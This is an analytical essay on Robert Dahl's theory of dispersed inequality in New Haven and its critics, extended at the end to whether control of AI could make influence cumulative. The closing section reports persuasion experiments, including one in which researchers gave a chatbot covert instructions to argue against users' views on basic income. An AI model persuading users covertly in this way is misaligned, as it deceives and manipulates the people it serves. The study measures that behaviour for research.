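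Stone and Whelan concluded that Dahl's complicated theory had "quite limited empirical support". They thought he left several assumptions largely unexamined, including his belief that mayoral contests track shifts in power. They also thought later events counted against his theory. After the racial conflict of the 1960s and New York's fiscal crisis of 1975, political scientists found it hard to keep treating politics as independent of economic and social divisions, and the field began studying how city governments depend on private investment. Most of those events happened outside New Haven and after Dahl's research, so they bear more on his general theory of modernization than on his account of the city's mayors.

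### Black residents

In his table of stages, Dahl put the first stage at forty or fifty years for each immigrant group and at 166 years for Black residents. A theory in which groups rise as they settle in and find better jobs does not explain a delay that long. The law explains part of it. The constitution of 1818, which did much to weaken the patricians, also limited the vote to white men, and Black men in Connecticut did not regain it until after the Civil War. In the decades when Irish immigrants were first becoming voters, most of New Haven's Black residents had no legal way to become voters themselves.

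Dahl recognized that Black residents faced discrimination. As Petras quotes him, he wrote that they met "far greater obstacles than the average white person" in private social and economic life, but no greater obstacles than whites in pursuing their goals through politics. He also found that they were one of the two groups most active in campaigns and elections. According to The American Prospect, he expected them to follow roughly the same path as the Irish and Italians, with government jobs making up for the factory jobs they could not get.

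One of Dahl's own cases points the other way. A small businessman named Lebov wanted to put up metal houses for poor Black tenants in a white, mostly Italian, working-class neighborhood. The neighbors organized, won over some politicians and stopped him. Dahl presented this as an example of ordinary people using the political system, and it was, since citizens with little money and no standing beat a property developer. Petras asked what they had used it for. They had kept a poorer group out of their neighborhood, and once they had won, Dahl wrote, "few of them did anything again" (page 197). The houses may well have been as bad as the neighbors said. But the people who might have lived in them appear in the story only as the reason for the dispute, and anyone counting who won would record the dispute as a success for people of modest means.

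Petras also cited a block-by-block study by Bulkeley Smith, who concluded that segregation had grown in the 1940s. Blocks where 10 to 49 per cent of residents were not white increased from 28 to 62 during the decade. That figure alone is ambiguous, because a growing Black population would produce more mixed blocks even if segregation were declining. Smith's evidence about location is stronger. The new mixed blocks were about twice as common in industrial areas and in the district with the worst slums as elsewhere, and Black families who moved into white blocks often ended up in poorer areas than those other Black families were leaving. Even if Black residents were as active in politics as Dahl said, their activity was not getting them better housing.

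In 1954 Lee made George Crawford the city's first Black corporation counsel, its chief lawyer. But if Burtenshaw was right that none of the decision-makers of those years was Black, Crawford was another officeholder who did not shape policy. Peter Morriss, in the notes to *Power in New Haven*, wrote that Dahl "almost totally ignores" Black residents. He added that most of the important issues of the early 1960s concerned their treatment, including disputes over busing pupils between schools and integrating housing estates.

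The Arts Council of Greater New Haven's *A Neighborhood Champion Gets His Due* recounts that Fred Harris founded the Hill Parents Association in 1965, after pressing for better classrooms, working bathrooms and a Black principal at Prince Street School. A list of school decisions like Dahl's could easily leave out a demand for working bathrooms that nobody in authority had yet taken seriously.

Morriss thought that severe riots showed how excluded Black residents felt, and remarked that riots "are not usually part of a pluralist model". He dated them to the summer of 1968, a year too late. According to the New England Historical Society, the rioting began on August 19, 1967, and lasted several days, until the governor called up the National Guard. The Society also says that the rioters were Puerto Rican as well as Black, so Morriss's explanation covers only some of them. Dahl's table of ethnic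 groups does not include Puerto Ricans.

The 1967 riot does not by itself refute a description of the city in 1958, because redevelopment had displaced many more people by 1967 and riots broke out that summer in cities with very different politics. The time each group took to elect a mayor is stronger evidence against Dahl's expectation. By his dates, New Haven elected an Irish-born mayor about sixty years after Irish immigrants began to arrive in large numbers, and an Italian American mayor about sixty-five years after Italian immigrants did. It first elected a Black mayor, John Daniels, in 1989, when the city was 205 years old.

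## Whether one resource can be turned into the others

Dahl's history describes how wealth, social standing and public office came to be held by different people over a century and a half. Inequalities stay dispersed only while people who have the most of one resource have trouble using it to get the others. If a rich family used its money to gain power, or a mayor used public office to acquire money and popularity, the same people could again hold several resources, and a count from 1958 would soon be out of date.

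### How influence brings more resources

In chapter 19 of *Who Governs?* (page 227), Dahl explained that people can use resources to gain influence and then use that influence to gain more resources. He called this "pyramiding" and compared it to a businessman turning a small investment into a large company. He had politicians in mind more than the rich. A party worker with nothing but spare time might do favors for a ward, win a minor office, hand out a few jobs, and then rely on those jobholders for support at the next nominating convention. Richard Lee did something similar on a larger scale as mayor. He used his office to get federal money, the money to rebuild downtown, and the rebuilding to win elections.

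Pyramiding means using resources to increase one's total, which an even trade doesn't do. If A gives up two units of money for two units of office, A's total stays the same, and whoever took the money is richer. A's total grows only if the money brings in more than A spends, or if A can use a resource without using it up, as a banker can use the same reputation for good judgment many times.

The five citizens of the rotated city each held 15 units in total, and each led in a different resource. Their holdings of money were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose that each of them now gains half a unit of every other resource for each unit of money, without spending any. A gains 2.5 units in each of four resources, or 10 in all, while E gains only 2:

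| Citizen | Money | Standing | Popularity | Office | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 21 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| E | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 17 |

The totals now follow the order of wealth exactly. The only new leader is A, who has overtaken E in standing. B still leads in information, C in office and D in popularity. The average correlation between resources has risen from −0.25 to about −0.07, so by that measure the city's inequalities are still dispersed. A researcher who compared lists of leading people, as Dahl did, would find four different names at the top of five lists and would probably miss the effect of money.

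If the same thing happens every round, A overtakes D in popularity in the second round and C in office in the fourth, but does not overtake B in information until the ninth. Conversion can therefore go on for a long time before much of it shows up in a count of the people at the top. The half unit is arbitrary. Money may bring no popularity, or may even make its owner less popular, as seems to have happened to New Haven's manufacturers once immigrant voters could choose one of their own.

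### Resources that people leave unused

In chapter 24 Dahl separated how much people have from how much of it they use and how well they use it. Put as a formula, which is cruder than his discussion:

influence = resources held × share used on politics × skill

Most people in New Haven used very little of their political resources, and many did nothing political apart from voting. Dahl wrote (page 305) that politics in a liberal society is "a sideshow in the great circus of life", because people spend most of their time, money and energy on their families, jobs and friends. He called the unused resources "slack".

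Slack helps explain how a politician can rise from a modest start. Suppose a mayor has 10 units of resources and uses all of them, while a hundred citizens have one unit each and use 5 per cent. If they are equally skilled, the mayor brings 10 units to a dispute and the citizens bring a total of 5, so a full-time politician can prevail over people who together have ten times as much.

Slack also limits how far anyone can pyramid. If the mayor threatens something those hundred citizens care about and they start using 15 per cent of their resources, they bring 15 units to the dispute and win. The Italian neighbors who stopped the metal houses did roughly this, then went back to their ordinary lives. Dahl thought leaders usually expected such a response and avoided policies that would provoke it.

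Slack has two weaknesses as a protection for ordinary people. The first is that the rich have it too. If ten bankers with 20 units each raise their use from 5 to 15 per cent, their contribution goes from 10 units to 30, and nobody's relative position has improved. The second is that the citizens have to act together. Many people must hear about a proposal, decide it is worth an evening and trust others to turn up, while a banker can decide to act on his own. Slack is therefore most useful to ordinary people in disputes that are visible, local and easy to understand, such as a plan for ugly houses across the street.

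### What the notables had and what they lacked

Dahl thought New Haven's notables had surprisingly little control over the city, even though they seemed well placed to use the resources they had to gain others. In his account, they had money for campaigns, a reputation for knowing about business, contacts with one another and with officials, and newspapers whose owner shared many of their views.

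Dahl attributed this partly to how few notables there were. About 150 lived in New Haven, so even if they had all voted the same way, they would have been only a little over one in a thousand of the city's adults. Their money could pay for advertising and party workers, but the secret ballot had made buying votes much harder and less reliable.

The notables also disagreed with one another, and those in the suburbs had no vote in city elections. Their authority was also narrow. People might listen to a bank president on whether the city could afford a bond issue, but they had no reason to listen to him on how to promote teachers. Social standing was even harder to use, since most of the voters a candidate needed did not care about an invitation to the Lawn Club. In terms of the formula, the notables had many resources, used only some of them on city politics, and used them well on a limited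 range of subjects.

From this Dahl predicted that in an open conflict between the Notables and a much larger group of citizens, the larger group would win. He was probably right about elections, and Lee's career supports him, because most of the Economic Notables had originally opposed Lee. But the prediction is less useful for understanding ordinary decisions, most of which nobody fights over in public. Few voters would notice, let alone organize over, the terms on which a bank got a building site, and Notables who expected to lose an open conflict had good reason to seek agreements with the mayor instead.

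### The man who owned both newspapers

John Day Jackson had more resources he could try to turn into political power than almost anyone else in New Haven. He owned property and two daily newspapers, the morning *Journal-Courier* and the evening *Register*. He was a conservative who disliked taxes and public spending. If wealth and control of information turned easily into power over policy, the city should have had a frugal government in the 1950s that left most things alone.

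New Haven's voters did the opposite of what Jackson wanted. They elected a Democrat and kept re-electing him while he ran an exceptionally expensive redevelopment program. This is fair evidence that Jackson could neither choose the mayor nor stop the mayor's main project. Readers could ignore an editorial, and they also had radio, television and their neighbors.

But a publisher who cannot control elections may still affect them. Lee lost the 1951 election by two votes. If Jackson's papers persuaded even two people to vote for William Celentano instead, they kept Lee out of office for another two years, though no survey could detect an effect that small.

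Redevelopment is also a favorable test for Dahl's side, because most of the money came from Washington and from foundations, which gave Jackson, an opponent of local taxes, less to complain about. His influence would more likely have shown up in the ordinary city budget. If a mayor kept school spending down for fear of the next day's front page, Jackson would have gotten what he wanted without a dispute for an interviewer to ask about. His case is therefore evidence that newspapers could not easily be turned into control of the mayor's office, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they made mayors cautious.

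### Influence that business does not have to buy

Everything so far assumes that the rich must use their money to gain influence. Charles Lindblom, Dahl's longtime collaborator, came to think that business has influence even when it does nothing. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that a market economy gives business a "privileged position". As Manley explains, such an economy lets private firms make many of the decisions that matter most to the public, such as where to invest. A government cannot dictate these decisions, so it has to offer firms inducements. A mayor who wants jobs will therefore consider what investors want before any of them donates or calls. Lindblom concluded that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision".

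In the numerical example, A's money brought other resources without A spending any of it. Lindblom's argument gives a reason why this assumption might be realistic. It also explains why notables might hold few offices, attend few meetings and disagree about candidates without losing much.

Lindblom's argument, however, applies much more to business in general than to any particular businessman. The need for investment may have pushed every mayor of New Haven toward rebuilding downtown, but it did not determine which streets Lee cleared, which stores he courted or whose bank got which site. Businessmen's interests also conflict, since a policy that attracts a department store may ruin the small shops nearby. Lindblom identified a limit on what elected officials will try, but that limit may leave plenty of room for the kind of politics Dahl described.

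In their 1976 introduction, Dahl and Lindblom admitted that business is more than an interest group, and they went further. They called the distribution of resources in the United States "a major obstacle" to political equality, in a passage that *Goodbye to Pluralism?* reproduces, and wrote that making the country more democratic would require redistributing wealth and income. In another passage, which Manley quotes, they wrote that governments respond more to the better-off and so help to sustain "cycles of political effectiveness and ineffectuality" that perpetuate inequality. This comes close to describing pyramiding as the way a whole class of well-off people stays ahead, whereas in *Who Governs?* it had mostly been something that an ambitious politician did.

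Pierson thinks that Dahl and Lindblom "essentially defected" to their critics. Manley disagrees, and he has the better case, at least about their remedies. They still wanted a society of independent organizations, rejected central control, and expected change to come in small steps. They even recommended "smuggling" in reform through a series of modest changes. Manley finds this contradictory, because they were relying on institutions that favored the better-off to take away some of the advantages of the better-off.

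New Haven's history suggests that he was too pessimistic. The patricians held nearly every resource, so a cycle of the kind Dahl and Lindblom described should have kept them in power indefinitely. Yet constitutional reform, the secret ballot and party competition helped to end their rule without taking away their land or money. The reforms needed, however, a growing party that could benefit from them, and it is harder to identify an equivalent for redistributing wealth.

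Manley also complained that pluralists had never said how much inequality was compatible with their theory. Dahl called it "absurd" to say that pluralists thought every interest was equally able to defend itself. Manley accepted this but replied that a pluralist system must still require a rough balance among groups, or else a theory of elite or class rule would describe it better. He was right that pluralists had set no threshold. Dahl's definition of dispersed inequality also lacks one, because it requires a lead in one resource to be a poor predictor of a lead in others without specifying how poor.

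### Equal shares or separate resources

If money can buy political influence, a reformer can redistribute the money or try to stop it from buying influence. According to Manley, Dahl preferred to regulate the political effects of economic inequality, such as by controlling campaign contributions. He thought direct redistribution had little chance in the American system, where determined minorities can block it. Manley regarded this as a retreat, because if economic resources turn so readily into political ones, political equality seems to require equality of both.

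With conversion, the five citizens' totals ranged from 17 to 25. A reform that stops the conversion but leaves everyone's money alone returns all the totals to 15. A reform that gives everyone three units of money but leaves the conversion in place produces totals from 19 for A to 23 for E, since A has lost the one resource in which A led. In a city whose other resources are dispersed, blocking conversion therefore produces more equality than sharing out the money does. Walzer's attack on dominance rests on a similar idea.

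This favors Dahl only if a law can block the conversion. Contribution limits restrict one way of turning money into office, but they do not apply when a mayor fears that a factory will leave, because its owner has not given anyone anything. Dahl's remedy is therefore weaker, and Manley's stronger, the more business's influence comes from its privileged position.

Dahl's later answer, in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), was that managers, not owners, control large corporations. He also argued that these corporations have so much power over people's lives that they are really public institutions, and that employees have at least as good a claim to govern them as stockholders do. He was in effect treating ownership and control as two resources with different holders. Manley replied that managers have to earn a return for the owners, so owners can leave daily decisions to others and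 still control the decisions that matter to them. Each description fits some firms. New Haven's list of Economic Notables grouped company presidents with large property owners, so it cannot help to decide between the two descriptions.

### Partners who pool what they have

People who lead in different resources can also cooperate without converting one resource into another. Clarence Stone developed this idea in *Regime Politics* (1989), his book on Atlanta. He defined power as the capacity to get things done, whereas pluralists and their critics had both defined it as control over outcomes. In his theory, elected officials have their own ideals and recruit people from outside government into a lasting coalition, or "regime", that can carry out projects neither side could manage alone. Schumaker, who tested several of these theories in Lawrence, Kansas, in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic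 Performance, and Community Power* (1991), summarized Stone's in a preface to a later edition.

Lee's alliance fits this description well. He contributed legal authority, votes and connections in Washington, and his partners contributed capital and labor. None of them had to acquire the others' resources. Although a count of leaders would show them as separate people with different strengths, together they could act almost as effectively as a single elite that held all these resources.

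Dispersed inequality still matters within such an alliance, because partners who need one another can bargain. A mayor who already owned the banks would not have to bargain with bankers. People who have nothing the partners need lose out. When the main question is who can help build something large, small resources bring little influence. A family in a neighborhood marked for clearance had a vote, but the alliance could get by without it more easily than without a department store.

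### A later test in Lawrence, Kansas

Schumaker studied 29 issues that came up in Lawrence in the 1970s and 1980s, including proposals for shopping malls, changes to the form of government and services for the poor. He interviewed participants, surveyed citizens and recorded which outcome each group preferred. This improves on Dahl's method because it covers routine matters as well as major ones, and because it compares what people wanted with what happened, so it does not depend on identifying who proposed or vetoed a policy.

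To find the notables, he asked participants who controlled investment or gave money to community projects, and who had social status or the community's respect. The 35 people named most often included developers, bankers, professors, a minister and the chancellor of the university. All of them were white, and six were women.

His list also bears on whether wealth and social standing go together. Four of the ten people with the most mentions for economic resources were also among the ten with the most mentions for social ones. Two unrelated groups of ten drawn from the 35 would share about three names, so within this small group, ranking high in one resource was a poor guide to ranking high in the other. But the 35 had already stood out from a whole town, where two unrelated lists of ten would almost certainly share no names. Two of the four were the editor and the board chairman of a newspaper.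 They were evidently Lawrence's counterparts to John Day Jackson, and had more social standing than most of the town's developers.

When notables took a position, their side won 72 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because the outcome the public preferred also won 72 per cent of the time, and the outcome most elected representatives preferred won on 88 per cent of issues. The notables never got their way against the people who formally made the decision. Five of the issues began with proposals from notables, and three of those failed: a rail-served industrial park and two shopping malls.

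Schumaker then used regression to estimate how closely each group's preferences matched the outcomes while holding the other groups' preferences constant. Elected representatives scored 0.62, notables 0.31 and citizens 0.26, where a larger number means a closer match. He concluded that only the representatives had significant direct power. The figure for notables was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

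That conclusion is reasonable, though the notables may have had more influence than it suggests. With 28 usable issues and six groups to separate, only a very large effect would have stood out clearly. The method also attributes influence through persuasion to the person persuaded. If a developer convinces a commissioner that a road is a good idea, the influence is credited to the commissioner. Schumaker recognized this and described the notables' power as indirect or coincidental. The Lawrence results are therefore good evidence that notables could not overrule officials, but weak evidence about how often notables persuaded them.

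His individual cases are more useful for judging Dahl's forecast. About a dozen notables actively supported a proposal for a downtown mall, known as Sizeler after its developer. Commissioners rejected it and gave public opposition as a main reason. A local developer who was also a notable proposed another mall, Towncenter, and two successive commissions supported it. Voters then replaced three commissioners who favored it with three who had campaigned against it, and the new commission abandoned the plan. In both of these open conflicts over matters of real value to business, the side with greater numbers prevailed over the notables.

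Notables did better when they could keep a question from becoming an open conflict. Some who disliked a proposed ordinance called Lifeline organized a charity called Warm Hearts rather than campaign against the ordinance. The charity helped convince wavering commissioners that the public program was unnecessary. Money became influence over policy in a way that a study of campaign donations would miss, and the people who used it could reasonably say they were being generous.

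Something similar may have happened with the form of government. In 1977 many notables opposed a plan to elect commissioners by ward, and voters rejected it. The ballot had combined wards and a directly elected mayor with the loss of the city manager, whom most people wanted to keep, so voters could not choose wards without losing the manager. For the next ten years polls found more support than opposition for wards and an elected mayor, but officials treated the vote as final and nobody got the question back on the ballot.

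Schumaker also looked for signs of the pressure Lindblom had described. If the need for growth forces officials to please investors, they should respond less to the public when growth is at stake. In Lawrence, the correlation between responsiveness to the public and whether growth was at stake was almost zero (0.03). Schumaker pointed out that most people there wanted growth anyway, so officials may seldom have had to choose between the public and investors. Lawrence is also only one town, and a prosperous one with a university. Officials in a city that was losing its factories might have felt far less free to turn down a developer.

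### Money in national politics since the 1970s

The national evidence is about much larger sums. In *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, Pierson notes that Dahl and Lindblom published their revision when American economic inequality was near its modern low. The top 1 per cent's share of income later more than doubled, to roughly 20 per cent, and the top 0.01 per cent's share more than quintupled.

Corporations spent more of the growing wealth on lobbying than on elections. From 1998 onward, they reported about thirteen dollars of lobbying for every dollar their political committees spent on campaigns. In the same period, lobbying spending by corporations and trade associations rose from 22 to 34 times that of unions and public-interest groups. These ratios exaggerate the advantage somewhat, because companies often lobby against one another, as when banks and retailers disagree about card fees. But when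 businesses are united on a question, the other side has very little to spend by comparison.

Pierson also gives figures on conversion in the opposite direction, from office to money. In 1974, 3 per cent of departing members of Congress became lobbyists. By 2015, when he was writing, about half did. Former government staff made up 44 per cent of active lobbyists, up from under 18 per cent in 1998. At least part of what they sell must be access, because the market price of a former congressional aide falls considerably when the aide's old boss leaves an important position, even though the aide knows as much about policy as before. This is strong evidence that people can sell a political resource, in this case to those who hire lobbyists.

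Evidence that money changes policy has been much harder to find. Researchers have found little sign that contributions affect votes in Congress. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued in 2003 that there was so little money in American politics partly because it seemed to make little difference to election results. Mark Smith found in 2000 that businesses were not especially likely to win when they were united on an issue.

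Pierson thinks such studies look at the wrong set of disputes. People rarely start a fight they expect to lose, so most disputes that reach a vote are between fairly evenly matched sides. Suppose business would dislike a hundred possible laws. Its opponents think they have almost no chance on eighty of them and never try. They have an even chance on the other twenty, and they win ten. A researcher who studies the votes will report that business loses half its battles, even though it has escaped ninety of the hundred laws.

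The same reasoning explains why Dahl's test could record so few successes for the notables. It is stronger here than in the argument over Lee's advisory commission because it predicts the pattern that researchers keep finding. But it is not enough to settle the case, because business would also lose half of its open battles if it had no more power than anyone else. Telling the two situations apart requires evidence about the other eighty laws, such as how many people wanted them and why nobody proposed them. Pierson recommends studying the rules that winners leave behind, since a coalition that changes who controls the agenda, or makes a central bank independent, can keep benefiting after its opponents return to office.

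In 1964 Americans said by 64 to 29 per cent that government was run for the benefit of all the people, but by 2012 they said by 79 to 19 per cent that a few big interests ran it for themselves. Like Hunter's interviews, the poll measures only who people think has power. A columnist in The American Prospect, looking back on *Who Governs?*, thought that economic and political inequality were now "surely" cumulative. The donation and lobbying figures show convincingly that money now goes together with access. They do not show whether it also goes together with popularity, and candidates still need votes.

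### Families as a route from one resource to another

Chyn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Power*, studied the family backgrounds of American politicians in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Children from wealthy and privileged households were substantially overrepresented in elected office, and this changed little over the period. In those years New Haven's ex-plebes were taking the mayor's office from the manufacturers, so the city's change in leadership did not reflect a general one. The two findings are compatible because a privileged group can be heavily overrepresented and still supply only a minority of officeholders. Dahl's Social Notables, for example, were heavily overrepresented among his fifty leaders but were a minority of them.

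Chyn and his coauthors then tested whether families needed their money to win office. The end of slavery destroyed much of slaveholding families' wealth, but their children kept entering government at high rates. Something other than the lost wealth must have helped them, perhaps education, a familiar name, connections or the land they still had. So families may turn wealth into other resources early on and then no longer need it to win office, in which case taking the wealth away later will not remove those resources.

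The same research also includes a comparison of how such politicians vote, based on very close elections for the House of Representatives. Chance largely determines who wins these elections, so districts that narrowly elected someone from a high-status family should otherwise resemble those that narrowly rejected one. Representatives from the first group of districts were less likely to vote for taxes. Dahl's allies and critics have both sometimes argued that a politician's origins are a poor guide to whose interests the politician will serve, and this result weakens that argument. The effect is an average over many politicians, so it would not have helped anyone predict how Richard Lee, a factory worker's son, would get along with bankers.

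Relatives can also share resources that none of them holds alone. Hilgeford (2026), in *Kinship Interlocks*, describes a study by the sociologist Shay O'Brien of every elite and upper-class person in Dallas from 1841 to 1963. O'Brien looked for families that connected economic, social and political elites by blood or marriage. She called these families kinship interlocks, by analogy with companies that share directors. About 40 per cent of the city's upper-class lineages of 1910 still had upper-class descendants there after 1940, when the Depression was over. Among lineages in kinship interlocks, at least 82 per cent did.

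From more than a hundred case studies, O'Brien concluded that relatives protected one another from economic, social and legal trouble and pushed one another toward new resources. Upper-class adults whose only elite relatives belonged to the social or political elite stayed in the upper class more often than those whose only elite relatives belonged to the economic elite. This is consistent with what happened to the slaveholders' children, and it is some evidence against the view that wealth alone explains how the other advantages come together.

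The difference between 40 and 82 per cent probably overstates the effect of the ties themselves. Families with relatives in every elite had more resources to begin with, and O'Brien found that families with more resources lasted more often. They may also have been larger, and a family with more descendants is more likely to have one in the upper class thirty years later.

Her idea still exposes a weakness in counting individuals. Suppose A and D in the original rotated city marry. Between them they have the most money and the most popularity, and the second-highest standing and office. Each still has a total of 15, and they would appear on a list of leading people as two citizens with different strengths. In New Haven, Dahl would likewise have counted a banker and a party leader who were brothers-in-law as evidence that money and office were in separate hands.

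## Whether control of AI could make influence cumulative again

New Haven's resources stayed in different hands partly because each served a different purpose. A banker could pay for a campaign but could not supply the votes, and a popular mayor still needed investors to build on the land he had cleared. Artificial intelligence (AI) can serve several of these purposes at once, since the same system can earn money, answer people's questions about politics, argue with voters and do much of a planning office's paperwork. If only a few people controlled the strongest systems, they might come to have more of every resource than anyone else, as the city's patricians once did.

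In Dahl's terms, the argument has four premises:

1. A few people control the strongest AI.
2. They can convert that control into money, information, persuasion and administrative labor.
3. Votes and other people's cooperation, which defeated New Haven's notables, lose weight as AI replaces workers and officials.
4. Nothing disperses influence again.

Narrow control and easy conversion would be enough to make inequality cumulative in Dahl's sense. The premise about votes and cooperation explains why nobody could resist, and the premise about dispersal explains why the result would last. An argument with four premises can be weak even when each one is plausible. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent.

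### Who controls the strongest AI

Training and running a large model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, so computing power is a rough guide to who can do it. The research group Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The companies with the best-known models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a direct competitor. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together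 probably used less than half of the world total.

Even within the AI industry, different companies lead in different resources. Microsoft and Amazon have the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic need, and OpenAI and Anthropic have models that bring in customers for those chips. Google comes closest to the patricians' position, since it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and has a leading lab.

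This separation may not last. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total only triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

They would have about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls the example naive, and the increase would probably be slower, because spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year and developers that use most of the world's chips cannot keep growing faster than the supply.

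Within an AI company, the chief executive, the board, a few large shareholders and the engineers who can change a model's instructions each control something different. This is the old disagreement between Dahl and Manley over managers and owners, and measuring each company's share of computing power does not settle it.

Open models are the main evidence against narrow control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can run the model without asking permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared these models with the best closed ones, which companies sell without publishing the weights. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These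 lags grow daily until someone publishes a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

Three months is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are more trustworthy because developers cannot have trained their models on the questions. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is three months behind the public version is six months behind the company's internal version.

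How much a six-month lag matters depends on what someone wants to do with AI. A local party that wants help answering letters loses little by using last summer's model. The lag could be decisive if the leader's advantage compounds, for example because its AI helps to build the next AI, or if someone needs the advantage only once. Model weights are also of limited use without chips to run them. A neighborhood group could download an open model such as Kimi and run a single copy, while a company with a million chips could run enough copies to serve as an entire workforce. Open models therefore spread the knowledge of how to do things more widely than the capacity to do them at scale.

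A few companies control the strongest AI, but they compete with one another for customers, chips and, as the 2026 elections showed, political influence. This situation is closer to the earlier example of a city with many small elites than to the New Haven of 1800.

### From AI to money, and from money to office

Control of AI converts easily into money. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The American elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on whether that money then converts into political office.

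Super PACs funded by AI companies and investors spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave the same amount. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

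Both networks had poor results. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that favors data centers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's campaign for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost. In a Florida House race, Public First spent more than three times as much as its rival and lost again. Stan (2026) recounts in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

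These defeats are weaker evidence than they appear. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost without any AI money. The New York result was also partly a success for Leading the Future, which had wanted Bores to lose, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety as well. And the networks mostly avoided close general elections. Just before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to these races. Leading the Future preferred safe seats, where money cannot change the result but may win the gratitude of someone who is going to Congress anyway. Counting wins and losses misses that kind of influence, and Dahl's test would have missed it too.

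The companies also used very little of what they had, so in Dahl's terms the industry has enormous slack. Epoch AI reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is more than 600 times what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta put $65 million into a fund for the midterms and then took back $25 million. The industry's failure in 2026 shows that modest sums could not overcome unpopularity, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies spent ten times as much, or spent it on state legislatures. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California races that could affect AI regulation.

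More money might not give AI's owners much more influence while they disagree. In the New York primary, the two networks together spent over $20 million, largely to counter each other. Dahl had noticed that disagreement also weakened the Economic Notables. This weakness would disappear if a proposal, such as a heavy tax on computing power, threatened both networks equally.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

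AI might affect politics more through what it tells people than through what its owners donate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The people included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with AI by 21.

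AI's advantage over the debaters came mainly from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This suggests that AI persuasion depends less on rhetorical skill than on quantity, which anyone with enough computing power can produce.

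Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' influence was by then too small to detect. A campaign could talk to people just before they vote, so that the effect has no time to fade, but it would first have to get them to talk. The participants had been paid, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, which 3,160 people used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and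 some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle was getting the subject into conversation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40 per cent of the people with the secretly persuasive version never saw basic income mentioned. Velez and his coauthors concluded that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

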